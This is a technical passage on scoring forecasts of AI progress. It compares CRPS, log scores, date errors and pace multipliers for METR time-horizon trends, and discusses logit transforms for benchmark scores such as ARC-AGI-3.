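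The gap widens for larger misses. If the outcome had been two doublings above the median, the forecast with a spread of 0.3 would have had a CRPS of 1.83 and a log score of 21.9. Far from the forecast, the CRPS grows in proportion to the miss, while the log score of a normal forecast grows with its square. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, point out that this difference depends on the forecast's tails. For a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, both scores grow in proportion to the miss. A Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.3 would have a log score of 3.43 for Claude Opus 4.5, about half that of the normal forecast.

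On a single outcome, a forecast with the wrong spread can score better by luck. The next table therefore shows the expected scores when the true standard deviation of the errors is one doubling.

| Stated spread | Expected CRPS (doublings) | Expected log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 2.07 |

CRPS and the log score are both best when a forecast's spread is correct. But CRPS penalizes a spread three times too wide more than one three times too narrow, while the log score penalizes the narrow one much more. The choice of score could therefore determine whether a backtest favors an overconfident trend model or an overcautious one.

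### Taking logs before computing the CRPS

Because the CRPS keeps the units of the data, the largest values dominate its average over a growing series. Suppose a forecaster always states the correct lognormal distribution, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The expected CRPS is about 1.7 minutes when the median is 3.5 minutes, the level of GPT-4, and 72 minutes when the median is 150 minutes. On the log scale, the expected CRPS is 0.56 doublings in both cases.

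Some forecasts have an infinite CRPS when measured in minutes, whatever the outcome. Farmer and Lafond's full model is one example, because its Student t errors on the log scale produce a very heavy upper tail in minutes. You wouldn't see this in a simulation, because any finite set of draws has a finite score. On the log scale, the same forecast has a finite CRPS.

Epidemic counts also often grow exponentially, and Bosse and colleagues give three arguments for scoring forecasts of them on the log scale. One is that absolute errors on the log scale are relative errors, so the CRPS on that scale extends relative error to whole distributions.

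Another argument for scoring on the log scale is that it measures how well the forecaster predicted growth. If the starting value is known, the log error is proportional to the error in the growth rate. In the original units, underestimating the growth rate by ε over a time t produces an error only e^(−εt) times as large as overestimating it by ε.

The remaining argument is about equal weight. If a forecaster states the correct normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. When σ is proportional to the level of the series, large values have large scores, and taking logs makes the expected score roughly constant. (For Poisson counts, whose variance is proportional to the level, a square root does the same.)

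Bosse and colleagues tested these ideas on forecasts that teams submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub between March 2021 and December 2022, one to four weeks ahead. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, so they used the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS. They added one to every count before taking logarithms, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Bosse and colleagues report mean scores in the original units of 15,840 for cases and 31 for deaths, so deaths would have had almost no effect on an average over both. On the log scale the means were 0.27 and 0.23. The scores in the original units grew roughly as the median forecast raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89. Taking logs would have equalised scores for small and large counts if the power had been exactly 1, and taking square roots would have done so if it had been 0.5. Because the power was slightly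 below 1, small counts had slightly higher scores after taking logs. The expected scores of case forecasts with medians of 10 and 100,000 differed by a factor of about 2 on the log scale, but by a factor of more than 10 after taking square roots.

Moving to the log scale changed two models' average scores for cases most relative to the others. ILM-EKF improved because its overshoots were penalized less. The Hub's baseline model did worse because it often put substantial probability on zero, which makes a forecast extremely wide in relative terms. Average scores on the two scales also agreed noticeably less as lead time increased.

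For these comparisons, Bosse and colleagues excluded about 13% of the observations, mostly flagged data anomalies. They also removed a few badly wrong forecasts, less than 0.2% of any model's total, because these had too much influence on the averages. They caution that a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts.

All three arguments apply to AI time horizons, but the equal-weight argument holds only among forecasts with the same lead time. Under the random walk assumed earlier, the expected log-scale CRPS of a correct forecast is 0.24 doublings at 51 days, 0.56 at 273 days and 1.13 at 1,092 days, so an average over lead times still mostly reflects the longest ones.

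### Why log score differences don't depend on the scale

The choice between minutes and doublings doesn't affect comparisons by log score. Let u = t(y) be any smooth increasing transformation of the outcome, such as log₂ y. The density of a forecast on the new scale is its old density divided by the slope t′(y), so

−ln f_new(u) = −ln f(y) + ln t′(y).

The added term depends on the outcome and the transformation but not on the forecast, so it cancels when one forecaster's score is subtracted from another's. For log₂ y the slope is 1/(y ln 2), so the added term at 320 minutes is −5.40 nats.

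The CRPS has no such property. Substituting u = log₂ x into its integral gives

CRPS in doublings = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² / (x ln 2) dx.

The squared gaps are the same as in minutes, but a threshold of x minutes now has a weight of 1/(x ln 2). Thresholds near 60 minutes count ten times as much as thresholds near 600. The weights multiply each forecaster's gaps, so they don't cancel when we compare forecasters.

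The next table adds a forecaster who expected progress to accelerate and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a median of 600 minutes.

| Forecast | Log score, per doubling | Log score, per minute | CRPS (doublings) | CRPS (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 150, spread 1 | 1.52 | 6.92 | 0.67 | 101 |
| Median 150, spread 0.3 | 6.35 | 11.76 | 0.92 | 149 |
| Median 600, spread 1 | 1.33 | 6.73 | 0.54 | 189 |

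The forecast of 600 minutes has the best CRPS of the three when errors are measured in doublings and the worst when they are measured in minutes. Its log score is 0.19 nats better than the running forecast's on both scales. A single log score still depends on the unit (6.92 with time in minutes becomes 2.82 with time in hours), so a backtester should report the differences between forecasters' scores.

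### Scaled CRPS

Taking logs removes the effect of the level of the series but not the effect of lead time. Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS addresses this by dividing the average distance to the outcome by the forecast's own spread. With the sign changed so that lower is better, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The logarithm stops forecasters from improving their scores by stating an enormous spread. Bolin and Wallin designed the scaled CRPS to be what they call locally scale-invariant. If a forecaster's median or spread is slightly wrong, by a given fraction of the true spread, the expected penalty doesn't depend on how large the true spread is. The log score also has this property. Under the ordinary CRPS, the expected penalty is proportional to the true spread.

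For Claude Opus 4.5, narrowing the spread from 1 to 0.3 doublings raises the scaled CRPS from 1.15 to 2.69. When the true spread is one doubling, the expected score is 1.06 for a forecast with the correct spread, 1.75 for one three times too narrow and 1.36 for one three times too wide. The scaled CRPS therefore ranks these three forecasts in the same order as the log score.

Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 observations with changing volatility and counted how often the true model beat versions with the wrong noise level on each score. It won almost equally often on the scaled CRPS and the log score, and considerably less often on the CRPS. With enough data the true model would win on all three, but a backtest of AI trends has far fewer than 600 outcomes. In real pedestrian counts from 227 street segments in Stockholm, leaving out the roughly 20 segments with the highest expected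 counts halved the average CRPS but changed the average scaled CRPS much less.

The scaled CRPS can't score a bare median, or a simulated forecast whose draws are all equal, because the spread in the denominator is zero. Its values are also hard to interpret. Bosse and colleagues object that it doesn't measure relative error and can't be read simply as a distance, as the CRPS can. Equal weighting isn't always desirable either. In Bolin and Wallin's example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, it would give each person in a small county more influence on the score.

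### Normalised CRPS

Normalised CRPS divides the CRPS by another quantity to remove the units. The score remains proper if the divisor is a constant fixed in advance. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses such constants to score AI models' forecasts of simulated worlds in the strategy game Freeciv. Each model reads a report on the state of the game at turn 60, then gives five quantiles for a civilisation's number of cities, number of technologies or treasury at a later turn. The benchmark computes the CRPS from these quantiles and divides it by 40 for cities, 60 for technologies and 2,000 for the treasury.

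Across nine AI models, the average normalised CRPS ranged from 0.283 for o3 to 0.590 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rose from 0.134 at a lead time of 30 turns to 0.639 at 210 turns. The models ranked differently on yes-or-no questions, which were scored with the Brier score, and GPT-5.1 did best on those.

The divisors imply that missing by 40 cities is as bad as missing by 2,000 units of treasury, and different ranges could change the ranking of the models. They are also the same at every lead time, so part of the rise from 0.134 to 0.639 may come from larger values late in the game instead of harder questions. The average can also hide serious miscalibration. In a companion analysis, roughly half of the treasury outcomes at the two longest lead times were below the forecast's 10% quantile.

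Dividing the CRPS by the outcome makes the score improper, for the same reason that percentage errors reward low forecasts. A forecaster who believes the running forecast for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a median of 150 minutes, would get the best expected score by reporting a lognormal distribution with a median of 93 minutes. Dividing the total CRPS by the sum of many outcomes, as in WMAPE, weakens the incentive to report low. Dividing by past values, as in MASE, avoids it.

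Skill scores divide a forecast's score by the score of a reference forecast on the same outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. With a single outcome, a forecaster can improve the expected skill score by moving the forecast toward the reference, as with ratios of individual errors. They cite a proof that, for the Brier score, this benefit vanishes as the number of independent forecasts grows. Bosse and colleagues regard skill scores as largely unproblematic in practice, but that is less reassuring for a backtest with three outcomes than for one with thousands.

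### CRPS or log score for AI forecasts

A forecaster who simulates AI progress can compute the CRPS directly from the draws, but the log score requires a density. Forecasters usually get one by smoothing the draws into a curve. Jordan and colleagues warn that if the outcome lies in the tails of the simulated distribution, the estimated score may depend heavily on the amount of smoothing. In the forecast with a spread of 0.3 doublings, only about one draw in 7,400 would be above the Claude Opus 4.5 outcome. A simulation of 1,000 draws would probably have none there, so the log score would depend largely on the smoothing.

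Jordan and colleagues recommend a better method for models whose distribution has a known form once the parameters are fixed. A random walk with drift, for example, is normal on the log scale for any given growth rate and volatility. The forecaster can calculate the density at the observed outcome for each simulated pair of parameters and average the results, without smoothing any draws.

Published AI forecasts may also give some outcomes no probability. Suppose a forecaster spreads all the probability evenly, on the log scale, between 75 and 300 minutes, and the outcome is 320 minutes. The log score is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average log score, however many other forecasts it includes. The CRPS is 0.76 doublings. An infinite penalty is defensible if the forecaster really considered 320 minutes impossible, but it makes less sense if they published a rough range and left out the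 tails.

The log score also gives no credit for being close. If the outcome is 320 minutes, two forecasters might each have put 10% of their probability in the same narrow band around it. The first puts the remaining 90% near 300 minutes, and the second puts it near 10 minutes. Their log scores are equal, but their CRPS values are about 0.08 and 4 doublings. This is a strong argument for using the CRPS on questions such as how long a task AI will be able to complete, where a near miss is much more useful than a large one.

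Robustness is a weaker argument for the CRPS. Bolin and Wallin give an example with two models and two outcomes. Both models miss one outcome badly and by similar amounts, while the first model is clearly better on the other. The second model still gets the better average CRPS and the better average log score, because the shared bad miss dominates the averages. They also propose a robust CRPS, in which distances above a fixed limit count as equal to the limit. It remains proper, but it can't distinguish between misses of different sizes beyond the limit.

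The log score distinguishes more sharply than the CRPS between forecasters who gave an extreme outcome different probabilities. Suppose two forecasters both put nearly all their probability close to 150 minutes, but one gives a 5% chance to a jump to about 80 hours, five doublings higher, and the other gives it 0.1%. If the jump happens, their CRPS values are 4.5 and 5.0 doublings, a difference of about 10%. Their log scores, using the probabilities of the jump, are 3.0 and 6.9 nats, because the first forecaster considered it 50 times as likely. The CRPS would barely separate the two for a government that wants to know which forecasters anticipated a sudden acceleration.

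## Errors in value and errors in date

A log error measures the gap between the forecast and the outcome on a fixed date. Many questions about AI are instead about when it will reach a fixed level, such as doing tasks that take a skilled person a month. A backtester can score the same trend forecast by its error in value or its error in date.

### From doublings to days

Suppose a forecast doubles every D days and the outcome on some date is e doublings above it. The forecast line needs e more doublings to reach that level, and each takes D days, so it gets there late by

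date error = e × D.

The date error is the forecast arrival date minus the actual one. Like the log error, it is positive when progress was faster than forecast. For Claude Opus 4.5 the log error is 1.09 doublings and the forecast doubling time is 207 days, so the date error is about 226 days. The forecast trend reaches 320 minutes in early July 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025.

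Restarting the same trend from the new value brings every later arrival date forward by the same amount. With a 207-day doubling time, a trend starting from 60 minutes in February 2025 reaches a time horizon of one work month (167 hours) around the start of May 2029. Starting from 320 minutes in November 2025, it reaches that horizon in mid-September 2028.

The formula uses the forecast's doubling time because the date comes from the forecast line. A backtester could instead look up when AI models passed the forecast level of 150 minutes. GPT-5 did so on 7 August 2025, 109 days before the forecast date. The same miss is 226 days at the outcome's level and 109 days at the forecast's level because time horizons were growing faster than the forecast assumed. A date error means little unless the backtester also states the level at which it was measured.

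### Why errors in days favour fast forecasts

An error of one doubling equals 207 days on the 2019–2025 trend but only 89 days on METR's fit to models since 2024, so forecasts can rank differently when errors are measured in doublings than when they are measured in days. The next table converts the errors of the four growth rates tested earlier, all starting from 60 minutes.

| Assumed doubling time | Mean absolute log error (doublings) | Mean absolute date error (days) |
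|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 0.97 | 200 |
| 131 days | 0.51 | 67 |
| 89 days | 0.37 | 33 |
| 75 days | 0.64 | 48 |

The 131-day trend has a smaller error than the 75-day trend in doublings but a larger error in days. Converting an error from doublings to days multiplies it by the forecast's doubling time, so a forecast with a short doubling time has a smaller error in days for the same error in doublings.

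An extreme forecast could have time horizons doubling every day. It reaches all three models' levels within three days of the origin, so it is never early by more than the lead time. Its mean date error is 161 days, less than that of the 207-day trend, although its values are off by an average of 161 doublings.

The bias also affects sensible forecasts. If n is the number of doublings observed by day t, the date error is D × n − t, so lengthening the doubling time D by one day moves the forecast date by n days. High-growth outcomes therefore count for more, which favours a short doubling time. A forecaster with the running belief about Claude Opus 4.5 would minimise the expected absolute date error with a doubling time of about 138 days instead of 207.

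Choosing the levels before seeing the outcomes removes this bias. A forecaster then minimizes the expected absolute error in days by reporting the median arrival date for each level. For a series that never falls, such as the best time horizon so far, reaching a level by some date is the same event as being at or above it on that date. So if the trend line gives the forecaster's honest median value for each date, the date it reaches a level is also their honest median arrival date.

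### METR's range for one-month tasks

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to estimate when AI would reach a time horizon of one work month. Their introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but their discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. The shorter range fits their central estimate of mid-2029 and their statement that the 80% interval is about two years wide, so a backtester should probably score it and mention the longer one.

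Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the slope. Extrapolating from 60 minutes in February 2025 with doubling times of 166 and 240 days, the ends of their interval, gives July 2028 and January 2030. The range leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether their tasks represent real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty. It is therefore closer to a confidence interval for when the old trend crosses the level than to a prediction interval for when AI reaches it. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 with the faster doubling times in METR (2026), 131 and 89 days, gives September 2027 and February 2027, both before the range begins.

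Slope matters so much because the wait is the number of doublings still needed times the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching one work month would take about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. The date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true time horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

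### Curved trends and plateaus

When a forecast curves on the log scale, its doubling time varies with the level. Suppose the first doubling takes 207 days and each one after it takes 10% less time. The eighth doubling then takes 99 days, so an error of one doubling equals less than half as many days near one work month as it does today. A backtester can convert a small error into days by dividing the log error by the slope of the forecast at that point, but the only reliable method for a large error is to read both dates off the curve.

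Curves that all fit past data can give arrival dates years apart. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes of growth to METR's results on individual tasks. The shapes' scores for predicting held-out results, a form of log score, differ by at most about 6 points. The next table gives each shape's mean date for reaching a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets.

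| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The exponential and quadratic curves reach the one-month level 10 months apart and the 125-year level 31 months apart. According to the post, the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human completion times as exactly known.

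Data from before a plateau say little about when it will come. For a logistic (S-shaped) curve with ceiling C, let E be the exponential that it follows early on. The curve's value is

h = E / (1 + E/C), so h/E = 1 − h/C.

At 10% of its ceiling, the logistic is only 10% below the exponential, a gap of 0.15 doublings. At half its ceiling, where its growth in minutes starts to slow, the gap is one doubling. The running example has errors of that size even without a plateau. Kwa and colleagues therefore argue that without evidence of levelling off, it is essentially impossible to predict when or whether a plateau will come.

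In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a plateau is just as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's 15 frontier models and found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, had already occurred, on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

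The error measure accounts for much of that gap. Ge and colleagues measured squared errors in minutes, which their curve minimises, while METR's line minimises squared errors in logs. A mean squared error of 27 corresponds to a typical miss of about 5 minutes. That is 3% of the 173-minute time horizon METR then estimated for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in their data, but more than 150 times GPT-2's time horizon of 2 seconds. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curves on the same data used to fit them. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not as a forecast.

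The logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 for Grok 4 in July, which suggests a ceiling of around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had an estimated time horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. That estimate was very uncertain, but later models have gone well beyond 200 minutes.

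For a level of 289 minutes, this curve's log error is only about half a doubling, but its date error is infinite because the curve never reaches that level. One such case makes the average date error infinite, but leaving it out would hide the forecast's most important mistake.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Its projection is similar to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off. No error measure could have clearly distinguished the two forecasts before then, and later outcomes may lie above the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

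### Levels reached only at a release

The best time horizon rises only when a company releases a better model. In the running example it went from 121 minutes with o3 to 214 minutes with GPT-5, so every level in between has the same arrival date, 7 August 2025. The 207-day trend is 48 days late in reaching 122 minutes and 215 days late in reaching 214 minutes, so the date error for this one release depends on the level chosen.

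A backtester can reduce this arbitrariness by fixing several levels in advance, evenly spaced on the log scale, and averaging their date errors. Levels crossed in the same jump still provide only one piece of evidence. Revisions to the data can also shift arrival dates sharply. METR's older estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes, so on the older figures no AI model reached 150 minutes until GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025.

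### Distributions over arrival dates

If a threshold is n doublings away and a forecaster expects g doublings a year, the forecast wait is n/g years. When g is uncertain, dividing by it skews the distribution of arrival dates late. Suppose one work month is 7.4 doublings away and the forecaster's distribution for g is normal, with a mean of 1.76 a year and a standard deviation of 0.5. The median wait is 4.2 years, and the 10% and 90% quantiles are 3.1 and 6.6 years, so the late end is more than twice as far from the median as the early end.

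The mean wait is infinite, even though the belief gives only about a 1 in 5,000 chance to zero or negative growth. For large t, the probability that the wait is longer than t years is at least roughly n × f(0)/t, where f(0) is the density of g at zero. The mean wait is the area under this probability plotted against t, and the area under 1/t is infinite. If the belief gave no probability to values of g near zero, the mean would be finite. Whether the mean exists can therefore depend on the part of the distribution near zero, which hardly anyone has thought about.

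Medians and quantiles don't have this problem, even when a forecaster gives some probability to the level never being reached. Suppose someone gives 60% to the exponential curve in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and 40% to a plateau below one month. The median arrival date is then the 83rd percentile of the exponential forecast, around the end of 2028. The 90% quantile is "never", which is awkward to plot but accurately describes the forecaster's belief.

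The *AI 2027* team's forecasts have this skewed shape. In AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, two forecasters' simulations of when AI will code at least as well as the best humans both peak around 2027. In a fuller analysis, their medians were December 2028 and October 2027, and the median from the forecasting company FutureSearch was January 2032.

The level can also be uncertain. One of the team's experts gave an 80% interval of 16 to 4,000 hours for the time horizon AI would need to match human coders. The ends of that range are eight doublings apart, which takes 4.5 years if the horizon doubles every 207 days and about two years if it doubles every 89 days. When such a forecast misses, a backtester can't tell from the date alone whether the forecaster misjudged the speed of progress or the level required.

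### Scoring events that have not happened yet

Many arrival forecasts are still open when a backtester wants to score them. Leaving out the open cases favours forecasters who expect early arrivals, because the events that have already happened are the early ones.

Suppose each event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years, and the backtester scores forecasts after four. The median is five years. Among events that happened within four years, a forecast of five years is off by 3 years on average, while a forecast of two years is off by 1. If the backtester waited the full ten years, the forecast of five would have the smaller average error, 2.5 years against 3.4.

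A fair method for single dates is to replace any date later than today, forecast or actual, with today's date before calculating the error. In the same example, the five-year forecast then has an average error of 0.8 years and the two-year forecast has an average error of 1.6 years. Two forecasts later than today score the same, as they should, because nothing has happened yet to distinguish them.

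If a forecaster gives the probability that an event will have happened by each of several dates, the backtester can score each probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event had happened by that date, 0 if not). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The next table shows the scores of two trends on whether an AI model had reached 320 minutes. Both start from 60 minutes and use the random-walk spread assumed earlier.

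| Date of check | Reached? | 207-day trend: probability | Brier score | 89-day trend: probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2025 | no | 3% | 0.00 | 32% | 0.10 |
| 24 February 2026 | yes | 29% | 0.51 | 93% | 0.01 |
| 24 August 2026 | yes | 56% | 0.19 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

In August 2025, with the event still open, the 207-day trend had the better score. By August 2026 its average was 0.23, compared with 0.04 for the 89-day trend, which again benefits from hindsight. (The probabilities are for being above 320 minutes on each date. Counting the first crossing on simulated paths would make them somewhat higher.)

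With a check every day, the sum of the Brier scores approximates

∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ T])² dx, from the forecast origin to today,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of arrival by date x and T is the actual arrival date. This is the CRPS of the arrival date, in days, with the unknown part after today left off. For a single-date forecast, it equals the absolute error with later dates replaced by today's. The log score can also use open cases, by taking −ln(1 − F(today)) for an event that hasn't happened.

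The backtester should keep scoring forecasts after the event happens, up to the same final date for every forecast. Before the event, a probability of zero always gets a perfect score, so a backtester who stops scoring when the event happens never penalises forecasters who expected it much later. Like overlapping forecasts, daily scores for one event are not independent tests.

### Pace of progress

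Forecasters can also express errors as a speed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares actual progress with the scenario's quantitative predictions using a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, the project put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

For a straight log trend that starts from the right value, the pace after t days is the actual growth in doublings divided by the forecast growth, t/D. The log error is the difference between the two, so

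log error = (pace − 1) × t/D and date error = (pace − 1) × t.

In the running example, progress was faster than forecast, so all three paces are above 1.

| AI model | Lead time (days) | Log error (doublings) | Date error (days) | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 0.77 | 159 | 4.11 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 1.04 | 215 | 2.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 1.09 | 226 | 1.83 |

The forecast fell further behind with each model in doublings and in days, while the pace moved closer to 1. Like an error per year, a pace exaggerates an early jump at first. The scenario's prediction for OpenAI's valuation shows the same effect in the other direction. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, $500 billion valuations came in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that figure until October. The prediction was only about four months early, but the pace was about a third.

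Measuring pace also counts an error in the starting level as an error in speed. AI Futures Project found that AI's boost to software research was behind the predicted pace mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the early-2025 boost, so the low pace doesn't necessarily mean that progress was slow.

Whether progress appears on schedule also depends on the reference path. METR's 80% time horizon (the length of task an AI model completes 80% of the time) advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

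An overall pace depends on the averaging method. The project's averages over categories of prediction ran from 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the project trusted these figures less because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

A forecaster turns a pace into a date by dividing the remaining wait by the pace, which assumes that the pace will stay the same. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The project calculated that at 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

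The team later estimated the pace at roughly 70% to 90% and used 75% for its own projection. It had also dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, where progress had been surprisingly slow. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore can't be attributed solely to faster AI progress.

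## Benchmark scores with a ceiling

Time horizons have no upper limit, but most AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) are scored from 0 to 100%. If a forecast assumes that such a score keeps doubling at a steady rate, it soon exceeds 100%. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Claude Opus 5 raised the record on this benchmark from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Decoder). Another rise by the same factor would take the record to 117%.

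### Points, percentages and error rates

Suppose the forecast score is 90% and the actual score is 95%. The forecast is off by 5 points, which is about 5% of the actual score. The same forecast implies an error rate of 10% when the actual rate is 5%, so it is off by 100% of the actual error rate. The next table compares this miss with three others. Its last column is the log-odds error, defined below.

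| Forecast | Outcome | Points | Share of the score | Share of the error rate | Log-odds error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 | 50% | 6% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 55% | 5 | 9% | 11% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 5% | 100% | 0.75 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 | 1% | 100% | 0.70 |

Of the three five-point misses, the one at 90% is the smallest as a share of the score and the largest as a share of the error rate. The error rate matters to a company that pays people to fix every task its AI model gets wrong, because going from 90% to 95% halves the repair work, while going from 50% to 55% cuts it by only a tenth.

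Dividing by the actual error rate brings back the bias of MAPE, which favors forecasts of the error rate that are too low, and so forecasts of the score that are too high. Taking the log of the error rate avoids this bias, but the log barely changes when scores are low. When the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% to 7.8%, the error rate fell from 99.5% to 92.2%, or about a tenth of a halving on the log scale.

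### The logit transform

The odds of a score p are the share solved divided by the share unsolved. The logit, or log-odds, is the natural log of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

It is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and −4.6 at 1%. The log-odds error is the logit of the outcome minus the logit of the forecast, which splits into two familiar parts:

log-odds error = ln(outcome / forecast) + ln(forecast error rate / actual error rate).

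For a forecast of 90% and an outcome of 95%, the success rate contributes 0.05 to the log-odds error and the failure rate contributes 0.69. For a forecast of 5% and an outcome of 10%, they contribute 0.69 and 0.05. The measure therefore behaves like an ordinary log error near zero and like a log error of the failure rate near the ceiling. Counting failures instead of successes changes only its sign.

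The slope of the logit shows how much it stretches each part of the scale:

d/dp [ln p − ln(1 − p)] = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 / (p(1 − p)).

One percentage point equals 0.04 in log-odds at a score of 50%, 0.11 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. These values are symmetric around 50%, so they are the same at 10% as at 90%, and at 1% as at 99%.

If the log-odds rise by a constant b per month from a starting value a, then logit(p) = a + bt, and solving for p gives

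p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bt))).

The logistic curve described earlier applies here, with a ceiling of 100%. The logit turns this curve into a straight line, as the log does for exponential growth, and a trend drawn on the logit scale always predicts scores between 0 and 100%.

The logit preserves order, so the median forecast is the same on either scale. Symmetric intervals on the logit scale become lopsided when converted back to percentages, as they should near a ceiling. For example, a normal distribution on the logit scale with a median of 95% and a standard deviation of 1 has an 80% interval from 84% to 98.6%.

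### Scores of exactly 0 or 100%

A score of 0% has a logit of minus infinity and a score of 100% has a logit of plus infinity, so a single outcome at either score makes the average error infinite. Both scores occur in practice. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a launch score of 0.00% for Grok-4.20, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November 2026.

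The simplest correction replaces extreme values with a limit such as 0.1% or 99.9%. The limit is arbitrary, but it affects the size of the error. If the forecast was 95% and the outcome 100%, the log-odds error is 4.0 with a limit of 99.9% and 6.3 with a limit of 99.99%.

Another common correction adds half a success and half a failure. For k solved questions out of n, it gives

ln((k + ½) / (n − k + ½)).

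A perfect score then becomes 6.0 on a test of 200 questions and 7.6 on a test of 1,000, which makes sense because a perfect score on a longer test is stronger evidence. This only works for scores that count solved questions.

A backtester can also keep the score as it is and change the penalty. For a forecast x and an outcome y, both as shares, the penalty

y ln(y/x) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − x))

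is finite at y = 0 and y = 1, provided the forecast isn't exactly 0 or 1. It is one of the Bregman functions, with φ(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), so it rewards reporting the mean. It still counts misses near the ends more heavily. Missing 95% with a forecast of 90% costs 0.017, about three times as much as missing 55% with a forecast of 50%.

### Faulty questions and lucky guesses

The real limits of a benchmark may not be 0 and 100%. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, errors in a benchmark can hold even a perfect model below 100%, while random guessing scores about 25% on four-option questions. With a floor g and a ceiling c, the logit becomes

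ln((p − g) / (c − p)).

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer in the key, so the ceiling is 95%. The forecast was 90% and the outcome is 94%. The ordinary log-odds error is 0.55. Measured against the 95% ceiling, the error is 1.65, because the outcome is four points above the forecast and only five were possible. This corrected error depends heavily on the estimated ceiling. It is 1.14 if the ceiling is 96% and infinite if the ceiling is 94%. Unless someone has audited the questions, it is safer to report the ordinary error and show how it changes under one or two plausible ceilings.

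The floor matters in the same way for weak models. On four-option questions, a rise from 30% to 35% doubles the margin above chance, from 5 points to 10. The log-odds error between those scores is 0.23 without a floor and 0.77 with a floor of 25%.

### ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to 62.7%

ARC-AGI-3 is a hard case, partly because its score depends on how many actions a model takes as well as which levels it completes. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, each completed level earns the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and the total is an average over the games. The set used to test commercial models has 55 games. The log-odds of this score are still a useful scale, but they don't reflect the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks.

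The next table shows the record score from the benchmark's release in March 2026 to September. The scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the later two come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| AI model | Score | Log-odds | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.29 | | |
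| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.18 | 1.0 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.47 | 6.3 | 1.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.84 | 22.4 | 1.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.52 | 32.5 | 1.36 |
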